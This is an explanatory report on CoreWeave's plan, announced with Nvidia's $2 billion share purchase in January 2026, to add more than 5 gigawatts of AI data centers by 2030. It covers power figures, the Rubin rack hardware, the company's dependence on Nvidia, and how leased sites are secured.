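# CoreWeave's plan to build 5 gigawatts of Nvidia-based AI data centers by 2030

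## What did Nvidia and CoreWeave announce in January 2026?

CoreWeave is an American cloud company that buys graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in artificial intelligence (AI), installs them in data centers and rents out their computing power to AI developers and other businesses. The GPUs come from Nvidia, the dominant maker of such chips. On January 26, 2026, the two companies announced that CoreWeave would speed up a program to build more than 5 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, and that Nvidia had bought and paid for a further $2 billion of CoreWeave's stock. Apart from the share purchase, the announcement described intentions that depended on contracts the companies had yet to sign.

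### CoreWeave before the deal

Michael Intrator, Brannin McBee and Brian Venturo founded CoreWeave in 2017, according to The Information's *Coreweave* page. Intrator is its chief executive. The company listed on Nasdaq in March 2025. Its revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its net loss grew from $594 million to $1.2 billion over the same years. At the end of 2025, it had 2,189 employees and ran 43 data centers in the United States, Canada and Europe.

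CoreWeave's customers are AI labs, technology companies and, increasingly, ordinary large businesses. Most sign "take-or-pay" contracts for several years (five on average, by the end of 2025), under which they reserve a fixed amount of computing capacity and pay for it whether or not they use it. CoreWeave borrows against those contracts to buy the equipment. It competes mainly with the giant general-purpose cloud companies, several of which are also its customers.

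### Power, shells and AI factories

"AI factory" is Nvidia's name for a data center built to train and run AI models. Companies usually measure the size of these sites by the electrical power they can draw, rather than by floor area or number of chips.

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount of electricity used over a period, and for large users it is convenient to measure it in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws 1 GW for 1,000 hours uses 1 TWh. The 5 GW in the announcement is a measure of power. The sites' annual electricity use can't be calculated from it alone, because that also depends on how hard the computers run. The companies did not say whether the 5 GW covers whole sites, including cooling, or only the power that reaches the computers.

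For scale, CoreWeave told the US Senate in 2025 that it was running more than 250,000 GPUs on 360 MW in December 2024. That is at most about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, including each chip's share of the power used by the rest of the data center.

CoreWeave reports two power figures. *Active power* is the electrical capacity its working data centers already receive, and *contracted power* is all the capacity it has signed for, whether or not it is in use. According to its annual report, CoreWeave had over 850 MW of active power and about 3.1 GW of contracted power at the end of 2025, so well over two-thirds of its contracted capacity was not yet in use when Nvidia invested. On the *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Intrator described the inactive part as "latent revenue potential", which CoreWeave would turn into revenue only as it built and delivered the capacity.

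A *powered shell* is a finished building with an electricity connection, ready for computers. It is the stage between a signed contract and active power. CoreWeave has mostly leased such buildings from specialist developers. On CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, chief financial officer Nitin Agrawal said that once a developer hands over a building, CoreWeave immediately starts paying for the lease and power, and the new servers begin to lose book value, before any customer is paying. Fitting out the building takes one to two months on average, he said, and the site is typically earning revenue by the third month.

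This timetable helps explain the January deal's emphasis. If CoreWeave can fill a shell within about two months, most of the wait comes earlier, in finding land, arranging a grid connection and putting up the building.

### The share purchase

The companies completed the share sale three days before they announced it. They signed the purchase agreement and completed the sale on January 23, according to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a report that US-listed companies file after a significant event. Nvidia paid $2 billion in cash for 22,935,780 Class A shares, or $87.20 each. CoreWeave issued new shares and sold them only to Nvidia, in a private placement, so the cash went to CoreWeave and not to earlier shareholders.

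The new shares made up about 4.4% of CoreWeave, which had 419.0 million Class A shares and 106.7 million Class B shares outstanding at the end of January. Nvidia's new shares carry a smaller percentage of the votes because the Class B shares concentrate voting control with the co-founders. Nvidia already owned CoreWeave stock, and the purchase made it the second-largest shareholder, Angell reported in *With a $2 Billion Investment, Nvidia Just Became CoreWeave’s Second‑Largest Shareholder*.

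Nvidia's $2 billion investment would cover around 6% of CoreWeave's capital expenditure for 2026, which CoreWeave forecast a month after the announcement at $30 billion to $35 billion. The companies did not reserve the money for particular sites. In the joint press release, CoreWeave (2026) and Nvidia explained the investment only as a sign of Nvidia's confidence in CoreWeave's business, team and strategy.

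CoreWeave's shares rose 12% in early trading after the announcement, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA and CoreWeave Team to Break Through Data Center Real Estate Bottlenecks*. Some observers were wary of a supplier investing in its own customer, and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) called the deal the latest example of "circular financing".

### Four things the companies "intend to" do

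For everything beyond the shares, the companies wrote that they "intend to" act, and they listed four intentions.

Nvidia and CoreWeave intend to build AI factories using Nvidia's computing platform. CoreWeave has to find the customers and develop, build and run the sites, while Nvidia supplies technology and does none of the construction. The announcement's wording does not expressly exclude other makers' equipment.

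They also intend to use "NVIDIA's financial strength" to speed up CoreWeave's purchases of land, power and shell. This intention bears most directly on the 5 GW, but it is also the vaguest. Nvidia could lend money, guarantee a lease or sign one itself, and the companies did not say which. Intrator gave a partial explanation in February, when an analyst asked about credit support from Nvidia. He said a data center costs less when the contract is backed by an "investment-grade" company, meaning one that rating agencies judge unlikely to default. CoreWeave was still working toward that status. The backing matters because a developer borrows to put up the building and repays the loan out of the rent, so lenders care a good deal about who has promised to pay it.

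It is less clear how much CoreWeave would rely on this help. Intrator said in February that CoreWeave worked with Nvidia on sites "selectively", and in May that the arrangement allowed it to move faster "on an opportunistic basis". He also said that the company could find capacity on an enormous scale without Nvidia or anyone else, and pointed to 2 GW secured in the previous twelve months. Intrator has reason to play down dependence on a supplier, but the figure suggests that CoreWeave could sign large contracts before this deal existed. By his account, the 5 GW is not a block of capacity that Nvidia has set aside for CoreWeave.

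The third intention concerns software and would not add data center capacity. Nvidia publishes reference architectures, which are blueprints that other cloud companies and large businesses follow when they build their own systems with Nvidia equipment. The two companies planned to test CoreWeave's software and "work toward" including it in those blueprints. The software includes SUNK, which schedules computing jobs across large groups of machines, and Mission Control, which monitors the hardware and helps operators find and replace failing parts. If Nvidia includes them, CoreWeave can license software to operators of data centers it does not own. This part seems to have moved quickly, since by May Intrator was describing Nvidia's "qualification" of the software as already done.

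Finally, CoreWeave would be an early adopter of several generations of Nvidia products. The companies named the Rubin platform, which succeeds Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, along with Vera central processors and BlueField storage systems. They gave no quantities, prices or delivery dates. CoreWeave reported in May that it had signed its first customer contracts for Vera Rubin systems.

Some press coverage made these plans sound firmer than they were. Bowden (2026), in *Nvidia Invests $2B in CoreWeave Amid Expanded AI Factories Partnership*, wrote that Nvidia "will financially support" the purchase of land, power and building shells, but the companies had described this only as an intention.

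### What the companies were bound to do

In its filing, CoreWeave called the arrangement behind the four intentions a "collaboration framework". It attached the press release but not the framework, so investors could not learn from the filing what either company was obliged to do for the other. Neither the filing nor the release contains a penalty for missing the 2030 target.

Both documents end with long warnings about forward-looking statements. Listed companies attach these to almost everything because US law gives them some protection from investors' lawsuits over wrong forecasts if the forecasts come with adequate cautions. Most of the text is routine, but one part is specific to this deal. CoreWeave wrote that its statements about the expansion were subject to the terms of the framework, to certain conditions and to "future execution of additional agreements and/or order forms". It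 added that such agreements "may not be completed" or might end up with different terms. In the filing, it also told investors not to rely on the statements as a guarantee.

CoreWeave had set itself a target of more than 5 GW by 2030 with Nvidia's public backing, but neither company had a published obligation to reach it. That doesn't mean the companies were insincere. A program of this size takes hundreds of separate contracts with landowners, utilities, builders, lenders and customers, and nobody could have signed them all by January.

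### What the announcement left out

The target was also ambiguous. The companies said they wanted to "accelerate the buildout of more than 5 gigawatts", which could mean 5 GW in total or 5 GW of new capacity. On the same day, Bloomberg wrote of an effort to "add" that much, while SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia buys $2B worth of CoreWeave’s stock to accelerate AI factory buildout* (2026) that the sites would reach a capacity of 5 GW. The two readings differ by about 3 GW, the amount CoreWeave had already contracted. In February CoreWeave clarified that the 5 GW would come on top of its existing contracts, for a total of more than 8 GW. "By 2030" could also mean by the start or the end of that year.

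The companies left out several details that an outsider would need to check the plan. They published no list of sites, so nobody could look up permits or grid applications. They gave no yearly schedule, so nobody could tell in 2027, for example, whether the program was late. They also gave no total cost, named no customers for the new capacity, and did not say whether the electricity would come from the public grid, on-site plants or both.

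Alongside the release, Intrator published a CoreWeave blog post, *The Year AI Gets to Work*, which did not fill these gaps. In it, he repeats the 5 GW goal and promises to add capacity in ways that are "economically grounded and operationally sound", but most of the post deals with software and the spread of AI into ordinary industries.

In February, CoreWeave said it expected to double its active power to more than 1.7 GW by the end of 2026. That forecast and the accompanying $30 billion to $35 billion of spending were for capacity that customers had already ordered, not for the additional 5 GW. CoreWeave still gave only an end date for the 5 GW, with no yearly targets.

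## How much is running, and why does CoreWeave now speak of 8 gigawatts?

CoreWeave had more than 1.7 GW of active power at the end of September 2026, about twice as much as when Nvidia invested in January. It expected to end the year with more than 1.85 GW. Its 2030 target of at least 8 GW combines the "more than 5 gigawatts" of new capacity in the January target with the roughly 3 GW that CoreWeave had already contracted. To reach 8 GW by the end of 2030, the company would have to switch on capacity faster on average than it did over the past year, though not as fast as in its best quarter. If the deadline is the start of 2030, even its best quarterly pace would fall slightly short.

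### Active and contracted power by quarter

| End of | Active power | Added in the quarter | Contracted power | Contracted but not active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | nearly 470 MW | | 2.2 GW | 1.7 GW |
| September 2025 | about 590 MW | 120 MW | 2.9 GW | 2.3 GW |
| December 2025 | over 850 MW | 260 MW | 3.1 GW | 2.2 GW |
| March 2026 | over 1 GW | about 150 MW | 3.5 GW | 2.5 GW |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | nearly 500 MW | 3.7 GW | 2.2 GW |
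| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | about 200 MW | over 4.6 GW | 2.9 GW |
| December 2026 (forecast) | over 1.85 GW | about 150 MW | no forecast | |

CoreWeave reports both power figures with its quarterly results, usually rounded or as a minimum, so the differences between them are approximate. The June 2025 figures come from MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The September 2026 figures come from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, an analysis of the third-quarter results by Global Data Center Hub (2026).

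CoreWeave adds capacity unevenly. On its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Agrawal said that more than 300 MW of the second quarter's total came in June alone, more than in any earlier full quarter. If those sites had been ready a few weeks later, the second quarter would have looked ordinary and the third would have set the record. The average for the two quarters, about 350 MW, is a better guide to CoreWeave's recent speed than either quarter's figure.

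A site can also count toward active power before its computers are working and earning money. When the June electricity arrived, CoreWeave still had to put much of the equipment into service, which Agrawal expected to happen early in the third quarter.

CoreWeave has both missed and beaten its forecasts for active power. In mid-2025 it said it was on track to pass 900 MW by the end of the year, but it finished at just over 850 MW after a developer fell behind schedule. In February 2026 it forecast more than 1.7 GW for the end of 2026, and it reached that level by September. By then it had raised the forecast to 1.85 GW.

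### Why contracted power runs ahead

"Contracted" capacity is capacity that CoreWeave has secured for itself, whether or not a customer has ordered it. On the company's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) in November, Intrator said that more than 1 GW of the 2.9 GW then under contract was still available to sell. He expected most of it to come online within 12 to 24 months.

That delay is the main reason for the gap. A site's full capacity counts as contracted power once the contract is signed, but the electricity comes later, often in stages. In August 2026, for example, CoreWeave said it had contracted 360 MW in Indonesia, none of which would start adding to active power for about 18 months, or until about early 2028.

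Between September 2025 and September 2026, contracted power grew by about 1.7 GW and active power by about 1.1 GW. But CoreWeave switched on more power than it signed in the last quarter of 2025 and again in the second quarter of 2026. It then signed more than 900 MW in the third quarter, about 500 MW of it by August 11, and the gap between contracted and active power grew to its widest yet. Active power still grew much faster in percentage terms, nearly tripling over the year while contracted power rose by about 60%.

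A company that waits one to two years for its sites has to sign contracts well before it needs the power. A wide gap between contracted and running power is therefore not necessarily a sign of trouble. But the contracted total includes both buildings due next month and undeveloped sites due in 2028. Global Data Center Hub is cautious about the more than 1.3 GW that CoreWeave has contracted outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. It argues that in India and Indonesia, getting the grid connection, transmission lines and permits on time is usually harder than signing a power deal.

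In August, CoreWeave said it had more than 1.5 GW of potential capacity beyond its contracted power, in the form of land with access to electricity, options to expand existing sites and letters of intent. Some of that may since have been contracted.

### Why the November forecasts rose but active power did not

In November CoreWeave raised its 2026 forecasts for revenue and capital expenditure, mostly by lifting the low end of each range, but left its year-end forecast for active power at 1.85 GW. The revenue forecast went from $12.4–13.2 billion in August to $13.0–13.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The capital expenditure forecast went from $35–39 billion to $37–39 billion.

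Global Data Center Hub attributes the upgrade to "price and mix", meaning that CoreWeave charged more and sold a more profitable mix of services, but did not expect to have more megawatts running. Managers said that prices rose by about 25% across products in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. CoreWeave had already made the July increase when it gave its August forecast, so only the later one was new in November. Most customers are on multi-year contracts at fixed prices, so neither increase could raise revenue by close to the full percentage. Higher prices raise revenue only when CoreWeave signs new contracts, renews old ones or sells capacity for short periods.

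Timing probably contributed too. The power forecast is for a single day, December 31, whereas revenue builds up over the year. If CoreWeave starts running servers in September instead of November, it earns two more months of revenue from them but ends the year with the same active power. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company brought deliveries forward in the third quarter, and that this pushed capital expenditure above the forecast range.

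CoreWeave's accounting strengthens the effect because the company leaves equipment out of capital expenditure until it is in service. Servers installed at the June sites over the summer would therefore have raised third-quarter spending and revenue, although their electricity was already in the June total.

The unchanged forecast implies that capacity growth will slow at the end of the year. To go from just over 1.7 GW to 1.85 GW, CoreWeave needs to add about 150 MW in the fourth quarter, less than a third of what it added in the second. It may add more, since it forecast "more than" 1.85 GW. But it raised its power forecast in August, when it expected more capacity, and left the forecast unchanged in November.

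### How 5 gigawatts became 8

CoreWeave has since clarified that the 5 GW is an addition to its contracted power, which was unclear in January. On the February earnings call, Intrator spoke of adding more than 5 GW "beyond our already contracted footprint by 2030". In the shareholder letter at the front of the annual report, he gave the total as "8 plus gigawatts of active power", which matches the 8.1 GW reached by adding 5 GW to the 3.1 GW already contracted. He repeated the target in August, saying the company was "firmly on track to reach at least 8 gigawatts by 2030".

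The letter's 8 GW target is also for *active* power, which means electricity must be flowing to 8 GW of working data centers by 2030. That is much harder than only signing contracts for 8 GW by then.

The extra 5 GW is on top of the 3.1 GW that CoreWeave had under contract at the end of 2025. The company has kept the total at 8 GW while signing more contracts, so the new contracts count toward the 5 GW. By September 2026 it had signed about 1.5 GW of the 5 GW and had roughly 3.4 GW left to sign. Even if all of the less firm 1.5 GW from August became additional contracts, CoreWeave would still have to find nearly 2 GW more. Intrator's claim in August of "excellent visibility" to 8 GW therefore rested partly on sites the company had not yet secured.

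A total of 5 GW is still a useful lower benchmark. Many readers took it to be the target in January. CoreWeave had contracted about 4.6 GW by September 2026, so completing all of those sites without signing more would leave it slightly short of 5 GW.

### The pace needed

Suppose CoreWeave ends 2026 with exactly 1.85 GW. It then needs another 3.15 GW to reach 5 GW, or 6.15 GW to reach 8 GW. It has 16 quarters to add that capacity if "by 2030" means by the end of that year, or 12 if it means by the start. Dividing the missing capacity by the number of quarters gives the average amount CoreWeave must switch on each quarter.

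| Total active power | By the end of 2030 | By the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GW | 197 MW a quarter | 263 MW a quarter |
| 8 GW | 384 MW a quarter | 513 MW a quarter |

In the year to September 2026, CoreWeave added an average of about 280 MW a quarter. At that rate, it would pass 5 GW shortly before the start of 2030 and have about 6.3 GW at the end of that year. It would therefore reach 5 GW in time whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of the year, but would miss its own 8 GW target either way.

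CoreWeave has not said which date it means for 8 GW, and the pace it needs depends heavily on the answer. To meet the later date, it has to add capacity about 37% faster on average than it did over the past year. To meet the earlier one, it has to average more per quarter for three years than the nearly 500 MW it added in its record quarter, spring 2026.

Signing contracts looks easier than switching capacity on. If a site takes up to two years to come online, CoreWeave has until the end of 2028 to sign the remaining 3.4 GW, or about 380 MW a quarter. Over the past year it signed about 425 MW a quarter. That pace would be enough for 8 GW by the end of 2030, but CoreWeave has recently been switching capacity on too slowly to reach that total in time.

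A constant quarterly figure is only an average, though, and CoreWeave has been adding capacity faster over time. It added about 490 MW in 2025 and will add about 1 GW in 2026 if it meets its forecast. It would reach 8 GW at the end of 2030 if it then added about 215 MW more each year than the year before, going from about 1.2 GW in 2027 to almost 1.9 GW in 2030. In 2030 it would have to add an average of about 465 MW per quarter, which is close to its present quarterly record.

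The end of 2027 will provide an early check on that path. In February, Intrator said he expected virtually all of the 3.1 GW then under contract to be online by then, and steady acceleration toward 8 GW would bring CoreWeave to almost the same level. To get there from 1.85 GW, CoreWeave would have to add about 310 MW in each quarter of 2027, roughly twice what its forecast implies for the last quarter of 2026.

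## What hardware will fill the sites, and must all of it be Nvidia's?

CoreWeave plans to fill its new sites mainly with racks of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, and 5 GW would power about 1.2 to 1.6 million of them. Nothing the two companies have published requires CoreWeave to buy only from Nvidia. But as of its last annual report, all its GPUs were Nvidia's, because its customers' contracts specify them. Most of its other processors came from Nvidia's rival AMD in June 2026.

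### Rubin, Vera and BlueField

The "Rubin platform" in the January announcement is a set of chips that Nvidia designed to work together, with the Rubin GPU at its center.

Vera is a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs. Nvidia builds Vera into its Rubin racks, and in January it was also offering the chip on its own for the first time. CPUs have become more important because of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent that writes software has to run its code, usually in a "sandbox", an isolated environment where mistakes can't damage anything else. Sandboxes run on CPUs, and *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* (Gayton, 2026) describes them as the use for Vera at CoreWeave.

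BlueField chips move, protect and store data. Some are data processing units, which take over networking and security work from the other processors. CoreWeave already uses these to keep its customers' work separate. Nvidia also makes a BlueField-4 processor for storage systems. In *An Interview with CoreWeave Executives* (Kim, 2026), CoreWeave co-founder McBee said that customers now want more storage and more CPUs relative to GPUs than they did with earlier generations.

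### A rack that works as one computer

Nvidia sells Rubin GPUs in servers of eight, but its flagship Rubin system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVLink connections let every GPU in the cabinet communicate with every other at full speed. GPUs in separate eight-GPU servers have to communicate over a network instead, as 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* explains. This matters for the largest AI models, which engineers have to split across many GPUs that constantly exchange results.

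Each of these "rack-scale" systems weighs about 4,000 pounds and relies entirely on liquid cooling, according to Hashrate Index, so a site without liquid cooling can't run one.

CoreWeave had a Vera Rubin rack running by mid-June 2026. Nick Robbins, its vice president of corporate development, told Kim that CoreWeave was the first company to start one up and fully test it. The first customer cluster followed in early September, for Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin. Around the start of October, CoreWeave announced that the system was available in its cloud (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*). Robbins expected the heaviest deliveries throughout 2027.

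Cognition processed up to 4.8 times as much text per second on a Vera Rubin rack as on a GB200 NVL72, an earlier rack with Blackwell GPUs. That was its best result, on its own model, and the new rack also uses more electricity. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, part of a Korean technical series, puts the Blackwell racks at 120 to 140 kilowatts (kW) and Vera Rubin at 180 to 220 kW, roughly one and a half times as much. Cognition's best result is therefore closer to a threefold gain per unit of electricity, which is the more useful comparison for a company that measures its growth in gigawatts.

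### From gigawatts to GPUs

Converting a site's power into a number of chips takes two assumptions. One is how much power a rack draws. The other is the site's *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), its total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, a site needs 1.2 kW for every kilowatt of computing, with the rest going mostly to cooling. The sum is then:

- racks = site power ÷ (rack power × PUE)
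- GPUs = racks × 72

If a rack draws roughly 200 kW and the site's PUE is 1.2, each rack accounts for 240 kW of the site's power. Five gigawatts would then be enough for about 20,800 racks, or 1.5 million GPUs.

Nvidia doesn't publish a figure for rack power, according to the cloud company Spheron. The range that many websites repeat, 190 kW in an efficient mode to 230 kW at maximum performance, comes from a single analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo.

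Supermicro, a server manufacturer, sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, near the top of Kuo's range. The design fits 1,152 GPUs, or 16 racks, into 5 MW. That works out to about 313 kW per rack, presumably because the 5 MW also has to power networking, storage and other equipment.

| Basis | Site power per rack | Racks in 5 GW | GPUs in 5 GW |
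|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo's lower figure, PUE 1.2 | 228 kW | 21,900 | 1.58 million |
| Round figure of 200 kW, PUE 1.2 | 240 kW | 20,800 | 1.50 million |
| Kuo's higher figure, PUE 1.2 | 276 kW | 18,100 | 1.30 million |
| Supermicro's 5 MW design | 313 kW | 16,000 | 1.15 million |

The lowest total is probably the most realistic for complete sites. The formula assumes that GPU racks use all the power available for computing, but Robbins said CoreWeave redesigned its standard data center in 2025 to leave room for many more CPUs and much more storage next to the GPUs. If Supermicro's 5 MW leaves out some of the cooling, the true number is even lower.

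The GPU count also depends on what the companies meant by 5 GW, which they defined vaguely. If they meant only the power that reaches the computers, no adjustment for PUE is needed, and 200 kW racks would give 1.8 million GPUs. For CoreWeave's 8 GW target, every figure in the table would be 60% higher.

### Why the fleet will be a mix

CoreWeave will fill the sites with several generations of hardware, though all these totals assume a single product. In his letter to shareholders, Intrator described Nvidia's Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations running side by side. CoreWeave has spent 2026 installing mostly Blackwell systems, so Rubin and its successors will mainly go into capacity that opens from 2027 onward.

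Customers' contracts also slow the turnover. A customer who has reserved specific machines for five years expects to keep them, even if Nvidia releases two better generations in the meantime.

Rubin won't be Nvidia's newest design all the way to 2030. Nvidia has already shown a later rack, Kyber, which connects 576 "Rubin Ultra" GPUs. Each Kyber rack may draw up to 600 kW, according to Introl's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin breaks the GPU mold with 600-kilowatt racks*. A site that opens in 2029 might therefore hold far fewer racks than the table suggests, each with much more computing power.

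The number of GPUs is a poor measure of progress across generations. At the end of 2024, CoreWeave had about 700 GPUs per megawatt of active power. The Rubin estimates come to between 230 and 320 per megawatt, but each Rubin GPU does far more work. Nvidia has also changed how it counts GPUs. It used to call the NVL72 the "NVL144" because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each Rubin GPU separately. By the old count, the 1.5 million GPUs would be 3 million.

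### Is CoreWeave bound to use only Nvidia's hardware?

The January announcement did not rule out other makers' equipment, so it does not support the claim that the new sites will run exclusively on Nvidia hardware. No public document restricts the sites to Nvidia, though the unpublished collaboration framework could.

Press coverage from the day of the deal offers little support for the claim either. SiliconANGLE wrote that the sites would be "based on Nvidia's technology", and Bloomberg wrote that CoreWeave would be among the first to deploy Nvidia's coming products. *Nvidia invests $2B in CoreWeave for strategic hardware agreement* (Wang, 2026) called the investment part of "a larger sales agreement". That suggests a commitment to buy, but the companies announced no orders or quantities. Even a large order would not stop CoreWeave from buying from other suppliers.

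The main restriction comes from existing customers. CoreWeave said in its annual report for 2025 that all its GPUs were Nvidia's "as a result of our obligations in our current customer contracts". It can't fulfill those contracts with another company's GPUs unless the customers agree. Future customers could ask for other hardware, and CoreWeave has yet to sell much of the additional 5 GW.

CoreWeave does mix CPU suppliers when customers want it to. Its annual report mentions both AMD and Intel processors, and Robbins told Kim in June 2026 that the CPU fleet was "mostly AMD at the moment". He expected the balance to shift over time, given the interest in Vera. CoreWeave's fleet in 2026 was therefore not "exclusively Nvidia" if the phrase covers every processor.

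CoreWeave has considered at least one alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. In 2025, Google talked to CoreWeave and other specialist cloud companies about putting the AI chips it designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in their data centers. Those talks produced little, according to The Information. In spring 2026, executives from CoreWeave and two competitors, Lambda and Nebius, said they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon.

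Robbins explained the decision as a bet on demand. He argued that if 99% of the market wants Nvidia's GPUs, concentrating on them still makes sense even if that share falls to 90%. He added that the biggest users of TPUs, including Anthropic and Meta, are also among the biggest buyers of GPUs.

The argument is reasonable for a company with limited power to allocate, but the 99% figure may be skewed, because customers who want TPUs can go straight to Google and will seldom ask a company that rents out Nvidia chips. The Information also pointed out that all three companies depend on Nvidia as a supplier and investor, and in some cases as a major customer.

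There is demand for chips other than Nvidia's. Microsoft, a CoreWeave customer, is taking large clusters of AMD's CPUs and GPUs, according to *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters* (Morgan, 2026). AMD, Amazon and Google have systems that compete directly with Nvidia's rack-scale systems, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

### What CoreWeave gains from relying on Nvidia

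Early access to new chips is valuable while they are scarce. Intrator said on the August earnings call that CoreWeave's prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips were "setting new highs" (Fortune, 2026). A company that offers a new generation a few months before its competitors can win customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

That lead is short, however. By late July, Vera Rubin racks were also running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026). Nvidia also isn't working exclusively with CoreWeave, although it owned close to 13% of the company in August. It has a similar plan for about 5 GW with a rival, IREN, and Intrator described Nvidia's partnerships as "covering their bases", the Miami Herald reported.

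Using one supplier also makes the data centers easier to run. Patrizio reported that customers can operate the new Vera Rubin racks with the same tools they use for CoreWeave's Blackwell racks. Chen Goldberg, who heads product and engineering, said the aim was to get new systems into production within days. If CoreWeave added AMD or Google chips, it would have to test and maintain a second set of software and spare parts, and its staff would need a second set of skills.

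This may matter more if GPUs become easier to get. Drawing on interviews with 13 customers and potential customers, Vellante (2026) concluded in *CoreWeave's next test* that customers come to CoreWeave because GPUs are scarce, but that performance, cost and day-to-day operation give them reasons to stay. Thirteen interviews are too few to settle the question, but the result fits CoreWeave's decision to specialize.

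### What CoreWeave risks

CoreWeave has little protection if Nvidia raises prices or delivers late. According to the annual report, the company bought components through individual purchase orders and had no long-term contracts that guaranteed supply or payment terms. Suppliers could raise prices at short notice. The January announcement did little to change this, since CoreWeave still had to place the orders.

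CoreWeave handles rising component prices by fixing a customer's price when it orders the servers. If components become more expensive, it charges more in the next deal, Robbins told Kim. This protects CoreWeave's profit on signed contracts, but it doesn't help if prices rise so far that new customers buy less, or if a competitor can offer similar computing on cheaper chips.

Delays are harder to pass on. CoreWeave generally orders only what it needs for its customers, so it has few spare machines. Because those customers have specified Nvidia GPUs, it can't substitute another maker's while it waits. A fault in a new Nvidia rack, or a disruption at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which makes Nvidia's chips, could hold up many sites at once. CoreWeave would then be paying for finished buildings without computers.

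A second GPU supplier would only partly reduce that risk. AMD and Google also rely on Taiwanese factories for advanced chips, and software written for Nvidia's GPUs often needs work before it runs well on others. Boroditsky, the Nebius executive who appeared alongside Robbins, expected the software problem to shrink. He knew of several companies developing software to make it easier for customers to use different types of chips, and he predicted "a lot more diversity" in the long run.

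McBee and Robbins both said in June that CoreWeave's main bottleneck was powered shells rather than chips, though Robbins added that chips could become the main bottleneck in the future.

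## How does CoreWeave secure land, buildings and electricity?

CoreWeave has grown almost entirely by renting data centers. At the end of 2025, other companies owned all the ones it was using. It has since begun to build its own, and in August 2026 it expected to open the first by the end of the year. It relies mainly on the public grid for electricity. Because it rents, its growth depends on how quickly its landlords can finish buildings and connect them to power.

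### From a piece of land to a working site

Suppose a developer builds a 100 MW data center and leases it to CoreWeave. The developer first needs control of the land. It can buy the land or pay for an option, the right to buy it later at an agreed price. An option costs much less, and the developer can let it lapse if the site turns out to have too little electricity.

Next, the developer asks the local utility for a grid connection. The utility's engineers study whether the existing lines and substations can carry another 100 MW, and what the utility would have to build if they can't. The developer and the utility then sign an agreement on how much power the site will get, when it will arrive and who pays for the new equipment. CoreWeave warned in its annual report that power providers may also require a customer to arrange new generation, or to put up collateral in case it doesn't meet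 its obligations.

The developer can now build the shell, usually with borrowed money, which is easier to raise once a tenant has signed. CoreWeave counts the whole 100 MW as contracted power from the day it signs the lease, even if construction hasn't started.

The 100 MW becomes active power when the finished data center receives electricity, perhaps 30 MW in one quarter and the rest later. CoreWeave then installs and tests the racks and hands the computers over to the customer. According to the shareholder letter, customers' contracts generally start on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the promised capacity.

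| Step | Who does it at a leased site | How CoreWeave counts the 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the land | Developer | Not counted |
| Request for a grid connection | Developer | Not counted |
| Agreement with the utility | Developer and utility | Not counted |
| Signing of the lease | Developer and CoreWeave | Contracted |
| Construction of the shell | Developer | Contracted |
| Arrival of electricity at the finished site | Utility and developer | Active |
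| Installation of racks | CoreWeave | Active |
| Acceptance by the customer | Customer | Active and earning revenue |

The order varies. CoreWeave may sign before the utility has agreed to anything, or after the building is already up.

When CoreWeave controls the land itself, there is no lease to mark when the site's megawatts become contracted. CoreWeave left suitable land it had bought out of the contracted total it reported in August 2026, so a purchase alone is not enough for the megawatts to count. Presumably CoreWeave adds them once it has committed to a definite project there.

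### Leasing, renting and building compared

CoreWeave can lease a whole powered shell from a developer, rent space in a data center already running, or build on land it owns. These options differ mainly in how much CoreWeave has to pay before it has a working site.

| | Lease a powered shell | Rent space in an existing data center | Own and build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | The developer | The owner, who has already built it | CoreWeave and any partners |
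| Who bears a delay | The developer pays for the longer construction, while CoreWeave waits for revenue | CoreWeave, if it has to wait for a refit | CoreWeave and any partners |
| Typical speed | Often one to two years from signing | Fastest, if the building suits AI hardware | Usually slowest, when starting from bare land |
| CoreWeave's control | Over its computers, and sometimes the building's equipment | Mostly over its own computers | Over the whole site, shared with any partners |

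**Leasing** lets CoreWeave grow without paying for every building in advance. A developer finds the land and raises the construction money, and CoreWeave starts paying rent when it takes over the building. CoreWeave still has to buy the computers. Its accounts also include a growing depreciation charge for "power installation and distribution systems", which shows that it pays for some of the electrical equipment.

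The delay that held back CoreWeave's active power in late 2025 showed how the parties share the cost when a leased building is late. CoreWeave's operating profit for the third quarter was better than expected, partly because it wasn't yet paying for the unfinished buildings. But equipment was accumulating, and on its November 2025 earnings call, CoreWeave said the delay had increased its infrastructure not yet in service by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion.

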